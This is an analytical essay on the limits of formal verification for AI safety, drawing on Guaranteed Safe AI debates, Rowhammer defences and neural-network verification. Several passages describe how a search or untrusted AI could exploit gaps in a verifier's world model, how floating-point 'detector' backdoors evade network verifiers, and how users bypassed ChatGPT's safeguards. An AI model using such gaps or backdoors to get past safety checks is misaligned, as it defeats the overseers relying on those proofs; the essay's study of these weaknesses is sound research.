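Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the gap between a model and the world with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the landing software's own code would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He adds that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment and the lives at stake, do not have a proof that they won't crash.

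*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers Dickson. It concedes that no model represents the world perfectly, but holds that an inexact model can still be true. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Whatever follows from that statement is true as long as the temperature does stay below 50, regardless of its exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove safety for every behaviour in the set.

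Over-approximation can make useful properties unprovable. In the toy memory cell, we could no longer prove that a 1 lasts once the rule was loosened. Similarly, a verifier whose model allows every human action could not certify a useful adviser, because a person who may do anything can misuse any advice. Shrinking the set of allowed behaviours makes proofs possible again, but a real person may do something outside the set.

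The same reply gives an example of an abstraction that works without a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, using three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot's success is evidence that a simple model can be useful, but nobody has certified a limit on the three-spring model's error, so it isn't evidence that the model can be shown to be sound.

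In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has limits that better engineering cannot remove. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro has answered a similar objection based on the halting problem, the fact that no program can decide for every other program whether it will finish. He argues that designers don't need to verify every possible system because they can choose to build systems whose safety they can prove. Worst-case hardness does not rule that out, though it does limit what an AI system restricted to such designs could do.

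### How hard it is to leave the validity conditions

Omohundro's case is most convincing for fundamental physics. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the known laws describe everything in ordinary experience, which excludes black holes, the early universe and energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider, which exceeds Carroll's limit, needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets. Some cosmic rays carry far more energy, but one observatory detected only 27 of the most powerful ones between 2004 and 2007, and they would be extremely difficult for an adversary to produce. Omohundro therefore thinks people can bound the time and energy an AI system would need to leave the conditions under which the known laws are reliable.

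But engineers do not design memory chips or locks directly from fundamental physics. To connect their designs to physics, a verifier would need a chain of models, each sound relative to the one below it. Dalrymple and colleagues call the computational complexity of this approach immense. They suggest building up from approximate models, just as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

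Participants in the online discussion with Omohundro disagreed about whether such a chain exists even for familiar materials. One argued that physicists use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and fit many of them to measurements instead of deriving them. Engineers, on this view, then overbuild systems to suppress whatever the approximations miss, and someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the forms of ice that water takes under high pressure. Another replied that each simplification loses accuracy in a known way, so a physicist in doubt can do a more accurate calculation.

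That reply is reasonable for a physicist who knows which calculation to doubt. A safety proof has to be right about every action the system can take, including actions that nobody thought to check. The validity conditions also become much easier to leave at the higher levels of description:

| Abstraction | What takes a system outside its validity conditions |
|---|---|
| Known fundamental physics | Energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts |
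| Bits in the most vulnerable DDR3 module | 139,000 openings of one row, which take 7.6 milliseconds |
| "Only the right key turns the plug" | A pick and a light turning force |
| A neural network that computes with exact numbers | Running it on an ordinary computer, which rounds |

The chain of models is also incomplete for memory chips, because physics simulations do not fully match the disturbance that engineers measure.

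Omohundro accepts that engineering models can fail under attack. He writes that weak models are often enough against a typical human adversary, but that powerful AI adversaries will look for weaknesses in a design model and try to exploit them. He concludes that formal models must also include the ways someone could break the assumptions of the higher levels. As in the discussion of the lock, his guarantees are relative to a stated class of adversaries, and how accurate the model must be depends on that class.

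Dickson doubts that anyone can build models this detailed for the threats that matter most. A 2022 simulation of a single minimal cell, with two billion atoms, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a new virus may take years to show its effects. The starting conditions are just as hard to obtain. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

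A reader commenting on Dickson's post objected that the proposals ask for less than this. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and verifying that doesn't require simulating a body. The co-author added in reply that exact starting conditions matter only for models that make exact predictions. Both points are fair, but the narrower goal also gives a narrower guarantee. A synthesizer that cannot make any listed pathogen may still make an unlisted one, and an AI system that designs new viruses could readily produce designs for unlisted ones.

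### Whether the system can reach a way out

Rowhammer shows that a program can push memory outside the conditions where the digital abstraction holds by reading it in an unusual pattern. It does not show that every machine has such a weakness. An anonymous commenter with a career in hardware and software systems thinks people forget this, and complained in another online discussion that they use side-channel attacks as an "I win" button in arguments about secure software. The commenter said that nobody had used Rowhammer outside research in the eight years since its discovery, and that the target practically has to help by running the attacker's code.

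According to the same commenter, designers can build systems that are effectively impossible to hack if they give up some convenience. Such a system uses fault-tolerant, special-purpose hardware, cannot run outside code, and accepts very few kinds of input. Consumer computers lack these protections because buyers want fast, connected machines.

This is a good reason to establish the third premise separately for each system. It is less reassuring about AI systems whose job is to write and run programs. The advice to refuse outside code does not apply to them, because getting code onto the machine, usually an attacker's first obstacle, is already part of their job. The threat still depends on the hardware, since GPUThor flipped bits on some GPUs and none on others.

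An AI system's actions can also exploit weaknesses in other people's machines. One participant in the debate with Omohundro argued that a programmer can in principle prove that a program will resist attacks on itself. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule that out, the world model would have to include the server and its bug, so a model of every relevant future effect would have to describe every machine the AI system might contact.

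Omohundro wants to replace the vulnerable servers by having AI systems rewrite the world's software and redesign its hardware with proofs, so that an attacker has nothing to exploit. This makes modelling easier, because engineers can describe a machine built for verification more easily than one with unknown faults. He expects the transition to be very challenging, with possible "great hardship and loss of life", partly because older systems would remain open to attack until they were replaced.

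### What the search is rewarded for

Tegmark and Omohundro assert that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems with general intelligence will very likely find the vulnerabilities and exploit them. Dalrymple and colleagues support a similar point with the example of ChatGPT. Evaluators tested it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. People found both these workarounds and the 2026 attacks on graphics memory, and an automated search can try far more possibilities than they could.

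The same reasoning applies to gaps between the model and the world, which the proof does not cover. A search's chance of ending up in such a gap depends on where its scores come from.

A search scored on physical results can use variables that the world model omits, as Thompson's did. A search scored only by the world model is limited to exploiting the model's mistakes about the variables it includes. For example, suppose a model overstates the strength of one kind of joint. A search for the lightest bracket that holds a given load will favour brackets with that joint, because in the model they can be thinner than any others. The chosen bracket will then break more often than the model's average error would suggest.

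If an AI system learns about the world in training and later proposes actions to a verifier that uses a simpler model, it is in the same position as the owner of the whifnium piston. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has this structure, since the untrusted system that writes the proofs may know much more than the people who wrote the specification.

The specification has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimizes for it. They conclude that specifications may need to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning.

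### A bound that depends on the chosen policy

Dalrymple and colleagues deal with doubts about the world model by including uncertainty in the guarantee, and a footnote gives a simple example. Suppose a specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If somebody proves that a policy, a rule for choosing the system's actions, is safe relative to the model, then it should be safe in the real world with probability at least

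(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at one in a million and 1,000 steps, the bound is 99.9%. For a system that acts once a second for a year, *n* is about 32 million, and keeping the chance of failure under 1% requires ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. By a standard rule of thumb, *N* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*N*. To support that value of ε by testing, the engineers would need about ten billion error-free steps, which would take about 300 years at one step a second.

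The formula is correct if ε holds for the deployed policy at every step, whatever has happened before. Tests usually measure only the average error rate over the policies and situations that testers tried, and a selected policy can have a much higher error rate than that average.

Suppose one policy in a billion causes harm by exploiting a gap in the model, and the model is right about all the others. The average value of ε is one in a billion, so over 1,000 steps the formula gives a 99.9999% chance of safety. This is a valid lower bound for a policy picked at random, whose true chance of being safe is even higher. But if a search examines ten billion policies, about ten of them will exploit the gap. All ten can pass the verifier, because the model does not predict the harm. If exploiting the gap also gives the best score, the search will return one of the ten, and the chance that it is safe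 is zero.

| Policies searched | Expected number that exploit the gap | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

Finding a policy that exploits the gap matters only if the search then chooses it. Suppose policy scores follow a normal distribution and exploiting the gap adds a fixed bonus. The best of ten billion ordinary policies will score about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, so an exploiting policy with a small bonus will seldom beat it.

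| Bonus for exploiting the gap, in standard deviations | Chance that the top-scoring policy exploits it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | about 50% |
| 6 | 96% |

In this example, a gap that offers little advantage is therefore nearly harmless, even when the search includes several policies that use it. The danger rises steeply once the advantage is large. A search that builds on partial successes may also need far fewer than a billion trials to find a one-in-a-billion policy.

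The footnote describes its example as very simple, and the rest of the proposal calls for conservative models where possible, so this calculation does not refute the programme. But it shows that ε must be a bound for every policy the search could return. Tests with ordinary policies cannot establish such a bound, because it is a claim about adversarial robustness.

### Rounding errors in deployed networks

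Computer arithmetic is a clean test of these ideas because the gap between the model and the machine is small and well understood. Verifiers for neural networks typically prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. The proof treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds numbers and may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

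Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference. They added "detectors", short sums whose result depends on how the computer calculates them, to a network that reads handwritten digits. Computers often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218.

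One detector adds 512 ones, adds 16,777,216, then subtracts 16,777,216, which gives 512. If the computer starts with the large number, it loses each 1 and the result is 0. The detectors are connected to a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that makes it give wrong labels when a detector produces the unexpected result.

A different sum triggered the backdoor in some ordinary set-ups. The table gives that network's accuracy in two software libraries, by processor and batch size (one or ten images).

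| Pictures per batch | PyTorch, main processor | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, main processor | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The team then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test pictures. All ten detected the backdoor in the table, because their calculations happened to cover the dangerous result. Only four caught a harder version. None caught the detector with 512 ones, or a network that behaved well at the verifier's numerical precision and badly at another. With the precision attack, a user could certify the network with a 64-bit verifier, then run it on 32-bit numbers and get almost every label wrong.

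Szász and colleagues created these faults on purpose, and the detector with 512 ones did not go off in any of the eight environments they tried. The experiment shows that a proof about exact arithmetic can miss arbitrary behaviour in the deployed network if someone else chooses the network's weights. It does not show that ordinary training produces such detectors. The researchers have no verifier that solves the problem, and they expect that one would have to make strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

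The same issue came up in 2024 in the debate with Omohundro. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that one of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list would not yield useful bounds, because GPUs do not always give the same result for the same calculation and number formats vary. Omohundro replied that a verifier can avoid simulating the hardware by computing an interval certain to contain each true value, then proving that the final interval stays outside the unsafe region.

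Another participant objected that for a large language model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the intervals would grow too wide to be useful. A verifier would have to assume that rounding errors are random. The participant considered this reasonable in practice, but thought an adversary who controlled the order of the sums could influence the AI system to a dangerous extent.

Omohundro agreed that simple interval bounds can be too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the simplest method gives *x* − *x* a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the input into ten pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1, and cleverer methods can do better. He also conceded that bounding complex networks may not be fruitful, and would instead require the AI system to write a simpler program for the task, with a proof that the program is safe. The other participant thought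 that this would almost certainly make the system "cripplingly uncompetitive" with systems that act directly.

The detector with 512 ones supports part of each position. A textbook formula bounds the rounding error of a sum, whatever the order of addition, by multiplying the number of additions, the relative rounding error of one addition and the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Here the bound is about 1,026, so the interval around 512 includes 0, and a verifier that used it would have caught the detector. Intervals that cover every order of addition therefore exist, as Omohundro's argument requires. But this one extends about twice 512 in each direction, and in a network with many layers it would widen further at every layer.

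Whether to treat rounding as random depends on who can influence it. If nobody has tampered with the network and nobody controls the computer's scheduling, the assumption is about as safe as assuming that noise in a logic gate is random. It is much less safe if the network's weights come from an untrusted source or if the AI system can choose how its own calculations run.

### Do reliable plans imply accurate models?

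Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, as in many of the most worrying scenarios, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

The inference is weaker than it appears, because a planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct its mistakes along the way. A lock picker opens a lock without knowing in advance which pin is out of line, and Thompson's search produced a working circuit that nobody could fully model. A verifier has to be right in advance about everything the system might do.

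The argument has force if the dangerous AI system itself contains an accurate model. People could then ask an AI system to write the model down for the verifier. But a small checker can reject an invalid proof, not a false statement about steel or memory chips. Tegmark and Omohundro's method of accepting work from an untrusted system therefore covers the proofs but not the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having human experts audit the world model or testing it against models from the scientific literature, but both methods rely on what people already know.

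Their other answer is that every way of making AI systems safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather the same people did threat modelling directly, asking what they are worried about and why.

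Moving a problem into a proof's assumptions can be worthwhile. The seL4 kernel's proofs come with a written list of assumptions, so outsiders know that the proofs do not cover timing channels. Threat modelling also depends on somebody thinking of the threat. But a written list is useful only to the extent that people can test its entries, and no finite test can confirm the assumption that "the model includes every relevant effect".

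The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the result. The co-author's reply argues that verification deserves serious investment as part of a portfolio of safety research, but does not predict that the programme will succeed. Hatfield-Dodds also supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio, with formal proofs alongside experiments and testing, but he does not believe that any of the proposed approaches guarantees safety.

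## Ways to make a verified model hold against chosen actions

A proof about a machine loses its value when somebody acts on a variable that the model omits. Engineers can change the model to include the variable or allow for its effects, or they can change the machine so that nobody can change the variable enough to matter. Rowhammer is a good test of these remedies because researchers have tried several of them on it.

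### Putting the physics into the model

Proofs about programs normally assume that reading or writing one memory location leaves every other location unchanged. In *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, Berger and Naseredini (2026) replaced this assumption with a weaker one and worked out when the original still holds.

An operational semantics is a set of rules for how each step of a program changes the memory. In the ordinary rules, a write to location *x* produces one new memory. In Berger and Naseredini's rules, every read or write may also cause a fault, so it produces a probability distribution over memories. Each location *x* has a set of possible victims, the locations that an access to *x* can disturb. The main condition on faults is that

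every memory that a fault can produce is identical to the old one outside the victim set

The rules allow any faults inside the victim set. These faults may occur with certainty and may depend on one another, and in the worst case they corrupt every victim at every access.

One example program sets *x* to 1 and then adds 1 to *y* forever. Under the ordinary rules, *x* stays 1, but if *x* is in the row next to *y*, the chance that it is still 1 falls with every pass. Another program copies *y* into *x*, then compares the two and runs a piece of code only if they differ. Ordinarily that code never runs, but a flip in *y* between the copy and the comparison makes it run.

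The main theorem assumes that an access to a protected location has only unprotected victims, and that the program uses only protected locations. Then, for every starting memory, number of steps and permitted kind of fault, with probability 1 the program's protected memory, remaining instructions and order of accesses are exactly what the ordinary rules predict. The proof compares the faulty run with the ordinary one step by step. If the two agree on the protected locations, they read the same values and make the same choice next, and any fault changes only unprotected locations, so they still agree afterwards. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the argument.

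The theorem covers the worst permitted fault, so it gives adversarial robustness, but only for a suitable memory layout. If an access can disturb rows one or two places away, protected rows have to be at least three apart. A machine that protected all its data this way could use only one row in three. CATT, an earlier defence, saves memory by placing empty rows only between the operating system's data and other programs' data.

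The designer also has to know which rows are neighbours and how far the disturbance reaches. Manufacturers do not publish the layout, chips rearrange addresses internally, and someone has to measure the reach on each type of device. An opponent can find accesses that reach further than the measured distance. The Half-Double attack flipped bits beyond the immediate neighbours by combining accesses at different distances. A defence that left one empty row between data rows would have been unsound despite a valid proof, if the proof assumed that only immediate neighbours were at risk.

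Under the rules, a fault also depends only on the current memory and victim set, not on earlier accesses. Real Rowhammer faults result from the accumulated effect of many accesses, and Berger and Naseredini call this simplification a genuine restriction. They expect the proof to extend to faults that depend on earlier accesses. That seems likely, because the argument relies on where faults land, not when they occur.

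### Searching a defence for its worst case

Under the latest DDR5 standard, memory chips count how often each row opens and raise an alert at a limit, but how secure this is depends on the details of each design. Qureshi and Qazi (2024) showed in *MOAT* that an earlier design with its threshold set to 128 let an attacker open one row 1,150 times. They proposed a design, also called MOAT, that raises an alert at 64 openings, and described it as "provably secure". The standard permits a few more openings between alerts, so they calculated how many openings an attacker could reach and concluded that MOAT protects memory with a Rowhammer threshold as low as 99 openings.

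In *AutoPRAC*, Qu and Saileshwar (2026) tested such designs with a model checker, a program that searches the states a model can reach for one that violates a stated property. Researchers had previously judged counting defences by attack patterns written by hand. AutoPRAC models the defence as a state machine of limited size facing a worst-case attacker and, if the defence fails, produces the sequence of accesses that defeats it. It found a flaw in how MOAT resets its counters that lets up to 34 openings beyond the Rowhammer threshold go undetected. If that figure applies to the version meant for a threshold of 99, an attacker could exceed that threshold by about a third.

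Finding no flaw with such a tool would be weaker evidence than finding one. A flaw comes with an attack that engineers can replay on the full design, but a result of no flaws covers only the limited model, because the number of states grows too fast for anyone to check a whole chip. A design with *n* bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, and the seven-bit counters for one bank of 32,768 rows hold about 229,000 bits. The checker also assumes a fixed Rowhammer threshold, the lowest number of openings that flips a bit, although that number drifts over time.

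Counting openings can slow programs considerably. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) found that counting can be secure as long as no bit flips within 20 openings. The simulated slowdown was under 13% for ordinary programs on today's chips, but averaged 85% for future chips whose bits flip more easily. Qureshi and Qazi report an average slowdown of 0.28% for MOAT, while *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports 14% and attributes it to the time needed to update a counter at every opening. The two figures probably use different baselines.

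An opponent can also exploit the defence's overhead to slow the memory down. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads* describes an access pattern that can take up to 94% of the memory's throughput. *JENGA* (2026) targets real-time systems, which must respond by a deadline. Refreshing a row adds to that row's own count, so one protective refresh can lead to others.

Attackers can automate the search as well. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues gave AI agents seven defences that were too weak for the memory they protected. The agents had to find access sequences that flipped bits or stalled the memory, with full, partial or no knowledge of how the defence worked. The paper concludes that agents can defeat the secrecy that manufacturers treat as one layer of protection.

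### Allowing for more than can happen

Instead of modelling the missing physics in detail, a verifier can allow for any effect it might have within some limit. Berger and Naseredini do this inside the victim set. One common technique is nondeterminism, in which each step has a set of possible results and the property has to hold for all of them. Another is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range that certainly contains it. The rule for subtraction is

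[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

In the *x* − *x* example, the rule gives a range of −1 to 1 instead of 0 because it treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated numbers.

This waste can compound in a long calculation. Suppose a program knows an object's position to within 1 millimetre in each of two directions, and repeatedly turns the coordinates by 45 degrees:

*x*′ = (*x* − *y*)/√2  and  *y*′ = (*x* + *y*)/√2

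If *x* and *y* each lie within ±1, the interval rule puts *x*′ and *y*′ within ±√2. Each turn therefore widens the range by a factor of √2. Eight turns bring the object back to where it started, but the range is now 16 times as wide. After 40 turns the factor is about a million, and the verifier can only bound the object's position to within about a kilometre, although the real uncertainty is still about a millimetre. A proof that a robot stays out of a doorway would fail even if the robot never came near the doorway.

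Splitting each range into ten pieces reduces the waste for *x* − *x*, but a calculation with ten inputs then has ten billion cases. A better method keeps each result as a formula in the original inputs, so *x* − *x* cancels to 0, and 40 turns cancel out too. This is exact when the steps only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For other steps, the verifier has to approximate, and the ranges grow again.

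A poor choice of variable can also make a defence act earlier than necessary. *PVAC* (2026) gives an example with five neighbouring rows of memory, numbered 0 to 4. If an attacker opens rows 0, 1, 3 and 4 a quarter of *N* times each, the disturbance on row 2 adds up to *N*. A defence that only counts how often each row opens has to step in after *N*/4 openings, in case the other three rows are also active. When only one of the four is active, this is four times too early. PVAC counts the disturbance that each row has received, so it can wait until the total reaches *N*. The difference grows when opening a row disturbs rows further away.

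Over-approximation still assumes that the real behaviour lies inside the allowed set. There is no general rule for how wide to make that set, because the right width depends on effects that nobody has measured.

### Keeping the system inside its conditions

Engineers can also keep the model unchanged and prevent anyone from pushing the machine outside the range where the model holds. For example, a program might be allowed to apply any force up to 100 newtons to the tip of the steel bar. A steady force of 100 newtons bends the bar by 0.3 millimetres, well within the one-millimetre tolerance. But the 100-newton limit does not keep the bar within tolerance, because the program could reverse the force abruptly in step with the bar's 41-hertz swing and, at 1% damping, move the tip by about 20 millimetres.

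The engineer can filter the program's commands to the motor, passing slow forces and weakening fast ones. A simple filter with a cut-off of 4 hertz weakens a 41-hertz force about tenfold, so the worst case is still a little over 2 millimetres. Two such filters in a row weaken it about a hundredfold, and the worst case falls to about half a millimetre. This bound holds for every program because it depends only on the filters and the bar. The filters also slow the arm, which now takes about a fifth of a second to respond fully.

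The bound can still fail if the bar changes. If the arm picks up a ten-kilogram weight, its natural frequency drops to about 23 hertz, where the filters are less effective, and the weight bends the bar by 0.3 millimetres. The worst case is then about 1.2 millimetres. The engineer has to anticipate this and limit the load too.

Designers have to write such limits precisely before they can prove that a machine respects them. Fraunhofer IESE's *DRAM Bench* turns the specifications of memory chips into timed Petri nets, a mathematical notation for states, events and delays. Its developers hope that manufacturers will one day ship a formal model with each chip as well as a written data sheet, which would help engineers verify the chip's commands and delays. The model would include a limit on row openings only if the manufacturer knew the limit and was willing to publish it.

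A run-time check watches a system while it runs and intervenes when a condition fails. If the check *c* reads only the abstract state, it cannot separate two detailed states *x* and *x*′ that look the same at that level:

if *a*(*x*) = *a*(*x*′), then *c*(*a*(*x*)) = *c*(*a*(*x*′))

A fully charged memory cell and one that has lost nearly half its charge both read as 1, so checking the stored bits cannot reveal that a cell is close to flipping.

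A check can get around this by looking at past actions instead of the current state. ANVIL, a software defence for existing computers, monitors the memory accesses of running programs and refreshes memory rows that seem at risk. This works because engineers already know that repeatedly opening a row drains nearby cells.

The check can also compare the two routes of the commuting square while the machine runs. It records the abstract state, applies the abstract rule, and tests whether the next measured state agrees with the prediction:

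*a*(*x*_next) = *g*(*a*(*x*))

A sensor at the tip of the arm can check the rigid-body model's predictions against the arm's actual position, and error-correcting codes do something similar for memory. This comparison detects a failure even if nobody has modelled its cause. However, it detects damage only after the damage reaches the abstract variables, when it may be irreversible. It also misses information leaks, because the model's predictions stay correct during a leak.

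*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) combines signals of an attack's cause and its damage. In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party evidence about its own state. The prototype uses warnings from row counters, which the researchers had to simulate, as signals of the cause, and hardware error reports from the operating system's log as signals of the damage. Error reports also come from overheating, faulty connections and processor caches, so the distant party cannot be sure that an attack caused them.

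A check stated in abstract variables can detect a breach in a variable the model omits only indirectly, either because someone knows which actions cause the breach or because the breach leaves visible damage. A designer who needs an earlier warning has to add a sensor for the omitted variable, and that variable then becomes part of the model.

### Contracts that include timing

The contract between hardware and software, called the instruction set, specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. This lets processor designers make chips faster, but attackers can learn secrets from the resulting differences in timing. Intel left side channels out of the threat model for SGX, a protected region of its processors, and the Foreshadow attack later extracted SGX's core cryptographic keys. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026),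 an MIT doctoral thesis, describes decades in which designers closed one timing channel at a time and attackers found another.

Adding time to the contract and over-approximating it does not guarantee secrecy. A contract might say that a memory access takes either 1 or 20 clock cycles, since a cache can be fast or slow. Suppose a processor takes 1 cycle when a secret bit is 0 and 20 when it is 1. The contract allows every run of this processor, yet anyone who can time the access can learn the secret. Over-approximation is sound for properties of a single run, such as "this value is never negative", but secrecy requires that two runs look the same to an observer when only the secret differs.

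Lau's contracts therefore limit what may *influence* the timing, without fixing the timing itself. For each processor, there has to be some function φ such that

what an observer sees = φ(public information)

The designer may choose any φ. A cache may answer in 1 or 20 cycles depending on which addresses the program used before, because the contract treats those addresses as public. A multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, if the contract allows the hardware to reveal that. But two runs with the same public information must look identical, because φ never receives the secret. To prove that φ exists, Lau compares the real processor with a "shadow" copy that receives only public information. If the two always behave alike from the outside, the secret cannot have affected the timing.

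The thesis applies this idea in two methods. One of them, Granite, proves that a processor computes correctly and reveals only what the contract lists, namely the addresses of memory accesses, the outcomes of branches and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. Lau used it on a pipelined processor with branch prediction and interrupts, then combined the result with a proof about Salsa20, an encryption program, to get a single theorem that the program running on that circuit does not leak its secrets, cycle by cycle. People who rely on this theorem don't have to trust the contract, because it links the two proofs but does not appear in the final statement. The work also exposed a mistake in the contract, which had failed to treat certain writes to interrupt registers as public.

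MTIsolation's specification gives each program on a shared machine its own separate computer and connects these computers only through an agreed interface. When one program replaces another, the specification throws the old computer away and starts a new one. The verifier proves that the real, shared machine looks the same from the outside as these separate computers. The specification has no shared cache, so programs cannot affect each other through one, and the same applies to shared parts that no attacker has exploited yet. If a machine, including its main memory, met the specification, it could not have the leak that Woo, Saileshwar and colleagues found in the pauses of counting defences.

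This isolation reduces performance because designers have to divide shared hardware between programs and clear whatever a program leaves behind. In MI6, an earlier design that inspired this work, a program may get at most a fixed share of the memory bandwidth, even if its neighbour is idle, and the processor empties its caches and branch predictors when it switches programs. Lau proved isolation only for a simple multicore processor that executes instructions in order, whereas the fastest commercial chips execute them out of order.

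The proofs cover only the digital level. Lau excludes power use, temperature and radiation, and assumes that the circuit's bits behave as bits. Someone who lowers the supply voltage or hammers a row of memory can break that assumption, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the timing. The proofs also cover only safety, not whether the machine ever finishes its work, so a machine that does nothing could satisfy them.

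### Starting from fundamental physics

Each of these remedies leaves some lower level unexamined. One way to end the regress is to start from physical laws with no lower level that matters. If Carroll is right that physicists already know the laws for everyday energies, no undiscovered force can affect an ordinary machine.

The sound abstractions of physical law that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can form a chain. Suppose *a* maps the physics *f* to a circuit model *g*, and *b* maps the circuit model to a logic model *h*, and both maps are sound. Then

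*f* ∘ *a* ∘ *b* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g* ∘ *b* ⪯ *a* ∘ *b* ∘ *h*

The first step uses the soundness of *a* and the second uses the soundness of *b*, so the combined map from physics to logic is also sound. A designer could prove each link separately and reuse the proof. But the argument fails if any link is unsound, and the link from device physics to memory cells is still missing.

Carroll's claim only partly conflicts with Jaynes's view that every system has further undiscovered variables. The claim rules out new laws but not new uses of the known ones, such as a combination of materials or a pattern of memory accesses that nobody has tried. Rowhammer, for example, violates no law of physics. Someone with complete laws could predict it in principle, but only if they knew what to calculate and could finish the calculation.

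That calculation is infeasible for most machines. An exact quantum description of just 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a single memory cell stores tens of thousands of electrons. Verifiers therefore need approximations, and have to prove a limit on the error of each one.

The laws also do not specify the starting conditions. They apply equally to a chip made as designed and to one with a stray conductive path between two cells, so a proof about a particular chip has to assume something about what the factory produced. Even a perfect chip can be too sensitive to predict. In a metastable flip-flop with a time constant of 10 picoseconds, the voltage difference that determines whether the result is 0 or 1 grows by a factor of *e*¹⁰⁰ in a nanosecond. To reach 1 volt by then, it has to start at about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴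 volts, about 10⁴¹ times smaller than the thermal noise. The verifier could not predict the result from any measurement, so the model has to allow both.

Physical laws are more useful when the property does not depend on such details. Conservation of energy limits how far the tip of the steel bar can move, and we can apply it without a list of the bar's atoms. Moving the tip by δ stores at least ½*k*δ² of energy in the bar, where *k* is its stiffness at the tip, about 310,000 newtons per metre. A machine that can put no more than 0.15 joules into a bar at rest therefore cannot move its tip by more than a millimetre, whatever pattern or frequency of forces it chooses. This limit covers resonance and any other way of timing the forces, so we don't have to identify them in advance. It still relies on an engineering figure for the stiffness, and it fails if something else adds energy or softens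 the steel.

Few properties of a computer have this form. Flipping one bit takes very little energy, and if the bit is in a page table, the flip can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Any energy limit high enough for the memory to work would also allow the flip.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as evidence that theory makes structures safer than trial and error does. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. However, these bridges mostly had to survive weather and traffic, so the figures are evidence of passive robustness.

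### Which failures each remedy addresses

An abstraction can be wrong inside its own conditions, fail when someone pushes the system outside them, or leak through a variable it omits. None of the five remedies fully covers all three failures.

| Remedy | Wrong inside its conditions | Pushed outside its conditions | Leaking through an omitted variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the lower-level effect into the model | Yes, for that effect | Yes, up to the measured reach of the effect | Partly: Berger and Naseredini prove that Rowhammer adds no new leaks to a safe layout, but do not model time |
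| Over-approximate | Yes, if the real behaviour lies in the allowed set | Yes, as far as the allowed set extends | No, because a secret may decide which allowed behaviour occurs |
| Keep the system inside its conditions | No, though a run-time comparison can reveal the error | Yes, for limits that somebody knew to set | No, and the protective action may itself create a leak |
| Include leakage in the contract | Only at the digital level, where Granite also proves correct results | No | Yes for timing, no for power, heat or radiation |
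| Start from fundamental physics | In principle, if every link in the chain is sound | In principle, below about 10¹¹ electronvolts | In principle, but with no worked example for a whole chip |
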